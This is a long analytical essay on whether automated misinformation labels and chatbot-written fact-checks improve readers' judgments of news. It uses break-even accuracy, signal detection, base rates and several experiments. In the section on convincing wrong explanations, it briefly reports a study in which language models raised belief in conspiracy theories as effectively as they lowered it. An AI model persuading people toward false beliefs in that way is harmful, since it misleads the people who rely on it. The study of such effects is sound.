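A classifier breaks even when its accuracy equals the harm from a wrong label (18.0 points) divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right label (18.4 points). When the harm and benefit are about equal, the break-even accuracy is about 50%, whatever their size.

The harm from a wrong answer and the benefit from a right one need not be equal. In the flight simulator, each of the aid's failures did about four times as much harm as a success did good, so the aid had to be right about 80% of the time to break even.

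The break-even point is similar to the news experiment's across a wider range of judgments. *Beyond AI advice* analyzed about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including news headlines, deepfakes and medical images. The differences between its published estimates show that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. With those effects, advice helps overall if the AI is right more than about 49% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time, so advice raised overall accuracy by about three points.

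### Why 49.5% is not a safe minimum

With only 40 participants, the estimate has a margin of error of about 19 points, if the three averages in the formula are treated as unrelated.

A bigger problem is that the formula keeps the two accuracies fixed as the classifier gets worse. Tafur and Sarkar measured them in people who saw six wrong labels among 20. People who saw ten might have started to ignore the labels, which would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. If both fell in proportion, the break-even point would not change. But if readers trusted the right labels less and still believed the wrong ones, the break-even point would rise. Tafur and Sarkar tested only one level of accuracy, chosen because reported accuracies for detection algorithms range from 60% to 90%, so their data can't show which would happen.

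Under the formula, each extra point of classifier accuracy adds only 0.36 points to the reader's accuracy, although Tafur and Sarkar expect any improvement in the system to "translate directly" into better judgments by its users. A classifier that was right 90% of the time would bring these readers to 75%, unless they also came to trust it more.

The human-factors figure of 70% seems to contradict the 49.5%, but it may apply only to people who are busy with a second task, which Tafur and Sarkar's readers were not. Neither figure establishes how accurate a platform's classifier must be. At 50% accuracy, labels carry no information if half the stories are false and the classifier is equally good at identifying true and false ones. The accuracy needed for labels to help is probably somewhat higher, because even random labels push readers away from sensible answers.

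### The same data in signal detection terms

We can also convert the published percentages to d′ and c. As before, a false story counts as the signal, so a negative c means readers lean toward judging stories "fake".

| Label | False stories called "fake" | True stories called "fake" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 42.0% | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| "Fake" | 85.7% | 65.8% | 0.66 | −0.74 |
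| "Real" | 50.8% | 27.9% | 0.61 | +0.28 |
| Either | 75.3% | 39.2% | 0.96 | −0.20 |

Labels raised d′ from 0.53 to 0.96. The two middle rows show where the increase came from. Within each row, every story has the same label, so the label can't help readers tell the stories apart and d′ reflects only their own judgment. That judgment was no worse than without labels, which suggests that readers kept judging the stories and let the label shift their criterion. If they had instead adopted the label at random on some stories, d′ in those rows should have fallen to between 0.3 and 0.4. But each wrong-label percentage is based on only 120 answers, so each d′ could be off by about 0.3.

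Labels shifted readers' answers about as much when they were wrong as when they were right. A "fake" label raised the share of "fake" answers by 22.7 points on false stories and 23.8 points on true ones. A "real" label lowered that share by 14.1 points on true stories and 12.2 points on false ones.

*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, treating right advice as the signal and accepting advice as the response. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. The students in Snijders and colleagues' news experiment accepted wrong corrections almost as often as right ones, and their d′ was only 0.1.

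Tafur and Sarkar's readers also moved their criterion much less than they should have. A "fake" label shifted it by 0.67 standard deviations and a "real" label by 0.35, when the ideal shift for a reader of this skill was 1.60 in each direction. They behaved as if "fake" labels were right about 59% of the time and "real" labels about 55%, when 70% of both were right. If they made the same shifts with a worse classifier, the break-even accuracy would be 54%.

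The readers followed many wrong labels but still underused the classifier. For every 1,000 labeled stories, they made about 173 mistakes by agreeing with a wrong label and 148 by rejecting a right one, for a total of about 320. If they had agreed with every label, they would have made 300 mistakes, all from agreeing with wrong labels. They could have avoided both kinds of mistake only by knowing which labels were wrong.

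Despite the underuse, readers got most of the benefit. They moved their criterion only about a third as far as the ideal but got about three quarters of the possible gain in accuracy, 7.5 points out of roughly 10. The first part of a shift changes the answers that readers are least sure of, which are the easiest to improve.

These results are calculated from published averages, and individual participants' answers might give a different picture. Pooling people with different criteria tends to make d′ look lower than it is for a typical person. The ideal shift also assumes that readers know how accurate the classifier is, which these participants could not learn from experience. They performed less well than the labels allowed, but they may have made reasonable use of what they knew.

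### Would the classifier do better alone?

Readers with labels were right on 68% of stories, and the classifier alone was right on 70%. The gap is within the margin of error, but similar gaps are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

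The second comparison is slightly harsh on the combination, since the higher of the two solo scores in an experiment may partly reflect luck. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in that review used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The bird result exceeds the limit predicted by signal detection theory, which is about 84% if the two err independently and the AI gives only a yes-or-no answer. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on that type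 of case, which may have helped them decide when to follow it.

Judging unfamiliar news seems more like spotting fake reviews than identifying birds. Readers who are right about 60% of the time will usually be less accurate than the classifier, and should expect its help to make them more accurate than they would be alone, but not more accurate than the classifier.

The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also left out simple classifiers,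 so the 2024 review is the closer match for news warnings.

*Beyond Accuracy* also reports an experiment on the value of an AI's confidence scores. Every participant had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but in some versions the scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than in others. The better the scores, the more often the person and AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. On a scale from 0.5 (useless scores) to 1 (perfect scores), each increase of 0.1 added about two points to the pair's lead over whichever was better alone.

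News readers, though, usually can't leave the decision to the software. Whether the software would do better alone matters when a platform decides by itself to show a story to fewer people. But readers will form some belief about a story they see, with or without a label, so the fair test of a warning is whether the same readers judge stories better with it than without it.

### How many stories are false?

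Nearly all of these experiments used equal numbers of true and false items, but real feeds contain much less misinformation, as Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024) point out in *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*.

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best measurements of how common misinformation is on social media. In spring 2025, professional fact-checkers classified almost 12,000 posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Posts with more views were more likely to be sampled, so the results approximate what people saw. False or misleading posts made up 1.3% of the total on LinkedIn, 6.7% on Instagram, 6.8% on YouTube, 8.7% on X, 11.9% on Facebook and 20.1% on TikTok. By language, the share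 ranged from 5.0% in Spanish to 17.5% in French. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports consistent results from October 2025.

These figures probably overstate the share in a whole feed. The researchers collected most posts by searching for keywords on disputed topics such as migration and vaccines, and about half of the keywords were ambiguous or tied to misinformation. They also excluded entertainment and other irrelevant posts from the total. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the choice of keywords was the largest source of uncertainty. Accounting for it widened the plausible range for Slovak from 6.5–8.8% to 4.5–16.7%.

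Narrower definitions give much lower numbers. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) cites a study by Allen and colleagues of vaccine links on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged drew 0.3% of about 2.7 billion views, while links from sites rated unreliable drew 5.1%. The examples below assume that 5% of stories are false.

### When most warnings are wrong

Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of false stories and 70% of true ones, and 50 out of 1,000 stories are false. The classifier puts warnings on 35 of the false stories and 285 of the 950 true ones, so only 11% of its warnings are right. It also puts warnings on almost a third of the stories.

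The general formula uses b for the share of stories that are false, h for the share of false stories that get a warning and f for the share of true stories that get one:

share of warnings that are right = b × h ÷ [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

| Share of stories that are false | 70% classifier | 80% classifier | 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 21% | 31% | 50% |
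| 5% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |

*Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the same formula for software that searches the web for text in rare languages. In its example, 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in the language. If a filter wrongly accepts just one in 10,000 of the other pages, more than 99.9% of the pages it returns will be in other languages.

Misinformation classifiers have a milder version of the problem. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a detector of viral misinformation that missed 21% of short false texts and wrongly flagged 21% of short true ones. For long texts, the rates were 19% and 23%. If 5% of texts were false, about one in six of the detector's warnings would be correct.

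A stronger classifier helps, but many of its flags can still be wrong. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to look for cancer misinformation in Reddit posts. On a human-labeled test set, each model caught 98% of the misinformation. On the full collection, GPT-4o flagged 2.2% of posts and Gemini 2.8%, but they agreed on only 1.3%. If each model also caught 98% of the misinformation in the full collection, both would have flagged nearly all of it, so at most about 60% of GPT-4o's flags and 48% of Gemini's could have been right.

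Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can be 99% accurate without finding a single rare case. When 5% of stories are false, software that calls every story true is 95% accurate, far more than the 70% classifier, but it is useless because it never flags a false story.

### What happens to the gain

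The table gives rough estimates, based on Tafur and Sarkar's figures, of how the benefit to readers changes with the base rate if each kind of label keeps the effect it had in their experiment. The last column is for a system that shows only warnings, if a missing warning has no effect.

| Share of stories that are false | Change in accuracy with labels on every story (points) | Change with warnings only (points) |
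|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 | +4.4 |
| 20% | +4.7 | −2.5 |
| 5% | +3.3 | −6.0 |

With warnings only, the classifier makes readers less accurate when fewer than about 31% of stories are false. If 5% are false, readers would reject about eight more false stories and 68 more true ones per 1,000 stories. The two-sided system avoids this loss because its "real" labels support the many true stories. If readers take a missing warning as a sign that a story is true, as Pennycook and colleagues found, the warnings-only system would do better than the table suggests.

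The assumption of constant effects is hard to defend when only 5% of stories are false, though. Tafur and Sarkar's readers rejected 42% of true stories without any labels. In a feed where 95% of stories are true, readers like that would be right 58% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. An ideal reader of their skill would believe practically every story, even those with warnings, because 89% of those would be true. The classifier would add nothing to that reader's accuracy. A better reader, who would be right 80% of the time on an even mix of true and false stories, could gain about 0.3 percentage points.

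### How readers adjust to rare falsehoods

Real readers seem to adjust to what they usually see. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, showed people a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. After many true headlines, people were more likely to believe a false one, and after many false ones, they were more likely to reject a true one. They made these errors faster than other errors, and their expectations carried over when the mix changed. A later paper, *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reports the same pattern in a second experiment that rewarded correct answers.

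People who are used to mostly true news should therefore reject fewer true stories than Tafur and Sarkar's readers did, and miss more false ones. "True" labels could then correct fewer mistakes, and right warnings could correct more. But wrong warnings could also mislead more readers who had rightly believed a true story.

Research on searching images has found a similar pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target. According to Kunar, wrong cues from software also do more damage when targets are rare.

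People can nonetheless discard many false alarms if they can see good evidence for themselves. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 students to look for cancers in 300 mammograms each, 30 of which showed a cancer. An aid that was right 67% of the time flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the normal images, so 18% of its flags were right. When the students reported a cancer, they were right 61% to 68% of the time. They had trained beforehand until they could recognize cancers fairly well, but most readers can't recognize false news that well.

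The students missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only suspicious ones did. The message "Cancer Absent" seems to have reassured them more than seeing no message did. For news, this counts against labeling every story, even though the calculation above favors it. However, Patterson and Kunar had no group without the aid, so their results don't show whether it helped overall.

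In these experiments, only Butler and colleagues tested a remedy for misinformation at different base rates. They reminded some of their 1,387 participants to think about accuracy before using a simulated social media feed in which 50%, 20% or 12.5% of posts were false. They expected the reminder to work best when false posts were common, but it improved participants' sharing choices in the feeds with fewer false posts. A reminder can't put a wrong warning on a true story, so we can't infer much about classifiers from this result. But the experiment shows that researchers can run such tests with more realistic feeds.

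### When one mistake is worse than the other

We have assumed so far that believing a false story is as bad as rejecting a true one. If so, a reader with no other information shouldn't reject a story because of a warning that is right 11% of the time, since the odds are about eight to one that the story is true. But if believing a false story is more than about eight times as bad as rejecting a true one, the reader should reject it.

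About 2% of the unmarked stories are false, so the odds are 44 to one that an unmarked story is true. A reader who thinks believing a false story is more than 44 times as bad as rejecting a true one should reject unmarked stories as well. The classifier's labels change a reader's best decision only if the reader thinks it is between eight and 44 times as bad.

Whoever sets the classifier's cut-off can adjust it to the harm done by each kind of error. In the next table, the classifier's d′ stays at 1.05, the value for 70% accuracy on both true and false stories, and readers are assumed to reject every story with a warning and believe the rest. As before, 5% of stories are false.

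| How many times worse it is to believe a false story than to reject a true one | False stories that get a warning | True stories that get a warning | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04% | 58% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 25% |
| 10 | 47% | 13% | 16% |
| 19 | 70% | 30% | 11% |

If believing a false story and disbelieving a true one are equally bad, the best policy is to warn on about one story in a thousand, which is close to having no classifier. The cut-off that makes the classifier equally accurate on true and false stories is the best one only if believing a false story is 19 times as bad as disbelieving a true one.

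In aviation, a ratio like that is easy to justify. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers usually set alarms to go off readily because they assume a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They also cite Sorkin and Woods, whose analysis showed that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. Too many false alarms can create a cry-wolf effect that undoes the protection a low cut-off was meant to give.

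With news, the relative harm of doubting a true story and believing a false one depends on the story. Tafur and Sarkar's true headlines included one about a "rattlesnake selfie" that led to a $153,000 medical bill, and a reader who wrongly doubts it loses almost nothing. One of their false headlines claimed that 1,000 peer-reviewed studies questioned the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, and believing it could lead someone to refuse a vaccine. But a wrong warning on a true story about a dangerous drug could do just as much harm, so a low cut-off for warnings on all health news would not be safe.

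## Do written fact-checks from language models change the picture?

A label such as "fake" gives readers no explanation to examine. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can instead write a paragraph about the claim, with reasons and sources or a statement that the answer is unclear. Readers can then reply with questions.

These features could help readers notice mistakes, because an argument may be visibly weak or a cited article may be about something else. But giving reasons can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. He and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know more about a bare label usually has to leave the platform, while a chatbot supplies evidence on request, though some of it may be wrong.

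Written fact-checks are already common on X. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok had given about thirty answers for every post with a displayed Community Note, typically within about a minute of the question.

### ChatGPT without web search

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran an early test in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. For each of 40 real headlines about American politics, they told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They then sorted the replies into three verdicts.

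| Headlines | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The 2,159 American participants said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's reply under each one, a third could click to see it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

ChatGPT's replies did not improve discernment. People who saw every reply scored 4.5 percentage points lower on it than people who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

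Two kinds of ChatGPT reply measurably worsened readers' judgments. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines for which its replies were uncertain rose by 9.12 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. Because there were so few of them, the size of each effect may depend on the particular stories.

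The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but lowered belief in false ones by only about 2.4. With these headlines, then, readers had much more to gain from learning that a true story was true, and ChatGPT's fact-checks identified only three of the 20 true stories as true.

The comparison between ChatGPT's fact-checks and human ones isn't quite fair. DeVerna and colleagues added the human fact-checks a year later, at reviewers' request, so they did not randomly assign participants to one or the other. The human fact-checks also indicated whether the publisher was trustworthy.

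*Beyond AI advice* counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, which gives ChatGPT an accuracy of 52% and makes it unsurprising that readers gained nothing. But the replies were more informative than that figure suggests, because a reader who disbelieved every headline that ChatGPT called false and believed all the others would have been right on 34 of the 40. Participants could not have known that ChatGPT was mostly unsure about true headlines, however, and the pattern may not hold for other stories. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more likely to have seen the false headlines during training because they were older. A model without access to new information can't assess events it has never encountered, which they call the "breaking news problem."

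People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-check opened it for slightly more than half of the headlines. When they opened it for a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false, they were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. The fact-check probably didn't cause this difference, since people may have opened it for headlines they already believed. But the difference suggests that many had made up their minds before they read the fact-check.

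### A chatbot that searches the web

He and colleagues' more recent experiments gave a much better result. Their 705 American participants used a live chatbot built on GPT-5.1, which searched the web before answering. It began each reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and was instructed to cite at least three sources. Participants first rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again.

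The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot, each with its own list of news sites and instructions to reflect that side's principles. The 412 people in the first experiment used both versions, and the 293 in the second chose one. The chatbot gave the correct verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headlines were true.

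| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

He and colleagues also report these shifts as Cliff's delta, the chance that a random rating from one set is higher than a random rating from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0 means no overall shift, and 1 means no overlap. Correct verdicts produced values of 0.37 to 0.54, which the researchers call medium to large. Wrong verdicts produced values of 0.37 and 0.42 for true headlines, and 0.19 and 0.14 for false ones.

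Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones among both liberals and conservatives, even when the chatbot had opposing political leanings. The chatbot's politics affected trust only in true headlines that were far from the participant's own views. In the first experiment, trust in those headlines rose less when participants saw the chatbot as politically far from them than when they saw it as moderately far. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

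For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. If we leave out the inconclusive replies, the break-even accuracy calculated from the first experiment is about 51% for true headlines and 37% for false ones. The chatbot's accuracy was well above both, so its fact-checks helped overall.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbot helped and ChatGPT 3.5 did not. They had set up their chatbot for fact-checking and given it web search. All their headlines were less than six months old, while those in the earlier study varied widely in age. Their participants also talked to a live chatbot instead of reading screenshots.

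Better accuracy probably explains a lot, because it led the chatbot to confirm most true headlines. But it can't explain why this chatbot's correct "False" verdicts lowered trust by about 0.8 points, while ChatGPT's correct verdicts on false headlines had no clear effect on belief. The sources or the conversation may have made this chatbot's verdicts more persuasive. The procedure may also have contributed, because participants rated a headline, asked about it and rated it again, so they could guess that the researchers expected them to reconsider. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, and none used a chatbot that gave only a verdict, so the experiments can't show how much the chatbot's reasons, the sources or the chance to ask questions added.

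The chatbot also depended on fact-checks that people had already written. Every false headline came from a fact-checking site, and the chatbot had to cite such sites when it could, but no fact-check exists yet for a newly invented story.

### What "unsure" does to readers

Uncertain verdicts had different effects in different experiments. ChatGPT's unsure replies raised belief in false headlines, while the newer chatbot's "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in them. For true headlines, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in one experiment and slightly raised it in the other. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

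The difference may come from why each model gave an unsure answer. ChatGPT's typical unsure reply said that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened. The newer chatbot had searched and found nothing decisive. A search should usually find reports of a dramatic event that really happened, so a failed search is some evidence against the story. A gap in a model's memory is much weaker evidence. Neither experiment tested whether readers drew this distinction. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took an uncertain fact-check to mean that the claim was false.

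In the first of He and colleagues' experiments, the label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines slightly more than in false ones. It therefore acts as a weak warning on any headline that carries it, making readers more skeptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

More detailed information about uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. They were right 65.7% of the time with the model's plain answer, and 61.7% to 64.8% of the time with one of three displays of its uncertainty. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the model's estimates were overconfident, which would make them a poor guide to when it was wrong.

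### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, looked more closely at what explanations add. They used claims from a game in which people write true and false statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. ChatGPT 3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation of whether it was true. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time, compared with 59.5% without the passages.

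Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. Those who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. ChatGPT's explanation raised this to 74%, and the Wikipedia passages alone to 73%. But people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

The table separates the claims that ChatGPT's explanation got right from those it got wrong. In the last row, people saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, both written by ChatGPT.

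| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than they would have by guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't checking the wrong ones more carefully. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and just trusted ChatGPT.

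Yet 35% overstates the harm, because people who saw no explanation were right on only 49% of these claims. The wrong explanations therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points, while the right ones raised it by 26. In Tafur and Sarkar's experiment with bare labels, both effects were about 18 points. Explanations may thus have helped people somewhat to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small, so the 14-point drop has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the two experiments used very different claims.

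As with bare labels, people were right slightly less often than the 78% they would have reached by always agreeing with the software. When they wrongly rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess. For example, one person who had toured Alcatraz thought they remembered that its music room was as a false claim described it.

Language models can argue well for false claims as well as true ones. According to He et al., *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that language models raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they lowered it.

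### How accurate are automated fact-checks now?

The chatbot that was right on 80% to 91% of headlines was checking recent political stories, with access to web search and existing fact-checks. Accuracy on other claims can be much lower, particularly when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

Many researchers test systems on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence. Most are refuted, so a high score can be misleading. In the 100-claim sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), software that always answered "refuted" would be right 66% of the time.

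Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared a range of systems, including the two best from a 2025 contest that used AVeriTeC. The most accurate was right on 71% of the claims. The researchers scored it on each verdict from 0 to 1, using a measure that is high only if a system finds most claims of that type and is usually right when it reports one. It scored 0.83 for refuted claims and 0.73 for supported ones, but only 0.19 for claims with not enough evidence and 0.18 for claims with conflicting evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports the same weakness in a contest on claims that combine pictures and text, where every system scored close to zero on those two verdicts.

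The contest systems had to run on limited hardware with freely available models, so their results don't show what the best commercial models can do. Usmanova and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger commercial model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. Its accuracy was 87% with the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, 81% with only the claim, and 38% with passages from a simple keyword search. Letting it search again when its confidence was low raised the 38% to 48%.

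A commercial search engine should find better evidence than a keyword search, so 38% is probably too low for a chatbot on the open web. The 81% may be too high, because the collection dates from 2023 and the claims or their fact-checks may have been in the model's training data. Even so, the gap shows that a capable model can do much worse with poor evidence than with none. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) notes that the main tests supply clean and complete evidence, which makes them a poor guide to performance on a story whose facts are still emerging.

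A larger model doesn't necessarily check facts more accurately. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, with the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. The researchers oversampled claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. A small model was right on 186 claims, and one three times its size from the same family was right on 156. The larger models declined to give a verdict far more often and were no more accurate when they gave one. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, though they may have learned some of the answers in training.

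Some apparent errors also come from an answer key that is wrong or debatable. When two AI models reviewed 40 errors for Usmanova and colleagues, both judged that 38% were mistakes in the key or open to debate.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, tests how often leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had by then given their chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions, which improved some answers but also spread more misinformation. By January 2026, the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

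Later results vary with the claims tested and the product. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars and fake images, sometimes after Full Fact had published articles about them.

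These audits used only false claims, so they don't measure how often chatbots call true stories false, the mistake that harmed readers most in both headline experiments.

### Are rarer errors harder to notice?

As models improve, the mistakes that remain may be more plausible, and readers may stop looking for them. Some evidence supports each part of this argument, but none of the three experiments on written fact-checks varied how often the model was wrong.

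In the Wikipedia experiment, when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Among people who saw only the explanation, such contradictions accounted for 41% of correct rejections. Readers may lose this clue if newer models contradict themselves less, though this is conjecture because Si and colleagues tested only one model. They also found that ChatGPT tended to be wrong on claims that people found hard too, so readers had little knowledge of their own to help them catch its mistakes.

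The idea that readers will check less comes mainly from studies of other tasks. In the studies Schuler pooled, people checked alarms less when more of the alarms were right. In the image search Kunar describes, people missed more targets when targets were rare. People looking for a chatbot's mistakes might show the same pattern, but reading an argument differs from watching for an alarm or searching an image.

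The two experiments on headlines loosely fit the prediction. Wrong "false" verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 lowered belief in true headlines by 13 percentage points, while those from the more accurate GPT-5.1 chatbot lowered trust by about a quarter of the scale. But the experiments used different measures, stories and procedures, so they don't show that rarer errors caused the larger effect.

Readers may end up with fewer false beliefs if models make fewer errors, even if each error becomes harder to notice. People in the Wikipedia experiment agreed with 65% of the wrong explanations. With 22% of explanations wrong, that comes to about 14 accepted errors per 100 claims. If only 10% were wrong, readers who noticed none of the errors would accept 10 per 100 claims.

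This holds only where errors are rare. A chatbot that is nearly always right about well-documented claims may still often be wrong about new stories or conflicting evidence. Readers who have learned to trust it on well-documented claims could also trust it in these harder cases, where they would have the most trouble checking its answer.

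## Can readers be helped to notice when the classifier is wrong?

Making readers distrust the classifier altogether could lead them to accept fewer wrong verdicts, but they would also reject more correct ones. Readers in Tafur and Sarkar's study already made nearly as many mistakes by rejecting correct verdicts as by following wrong ones. A good remedy would reduce both kinds of mistake.

### Willingness and ability

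*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection analysis to measure how well people tell right advice from wrong (d′) and how reluctant they are to accept any advice (c). The average acceptance rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of +0.63, so people were bad at judging the advice and reluctant to take it.

The paper gives a formula for the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser, assuming that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. R is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's accuracy. H is the share of right corrections that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones:

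aided accuracy = R × A + R × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − R) × A × H

The sum includes the cases where the person and the classifier are both right, where the person keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, and where the person switches from a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice.

The table applies the formula to a reader who is right 60% of the time and a classifier that is right 70% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. "More willing" means c = 0, and "more able" means d′ = 1.

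| Reader | Right corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 65.9% |
| More willing | 58% | 42% | 68.9% |
| More able | 45% | 13% | 70.2% |
| More willing and more able | 69% | 31% | 73.8% |

The reader who is more willing to accept corrections accepts twice as many wrong ones as the average reader, but is still more accurate overall because the classifier is right more often than the reader. A rise in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people have become better at noticing errors. Without getting better at noticing errors, this reader can't exceed about 71% accuracy, however willing they are to accept corrections.

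To test whether a remedy helps readers notice when the classifier is wrong, an experiment has to include wrong verdicts and report their results separately from those for right verdicts. Several of the best-known experiments on explanations include no wrong verdicts.

### Explaining the label

In their second 2019 experiment, Seo and colleagues added a bar chart to the warning "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm". The chart showed invented scores for the reliability of the source and the truthfulness of the text and picture. In the first part of the experiment, 624 participants each judged eight headlines. Sensitivity was 1.20 without warnings, 1.26 with the plain machine-learning warning and 1.41 with the chart. The chart's gain over no warnings was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers didn't compare the chart directly with the plain warning.

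Only 12% of people who saw the chart said they trusted the warning "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 31% of those who saw a warning that named the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. Yet sensitivity was no higher with the fact-checkers' warning, at 1.33. People can evidently use an explanation without saying they trust its source.

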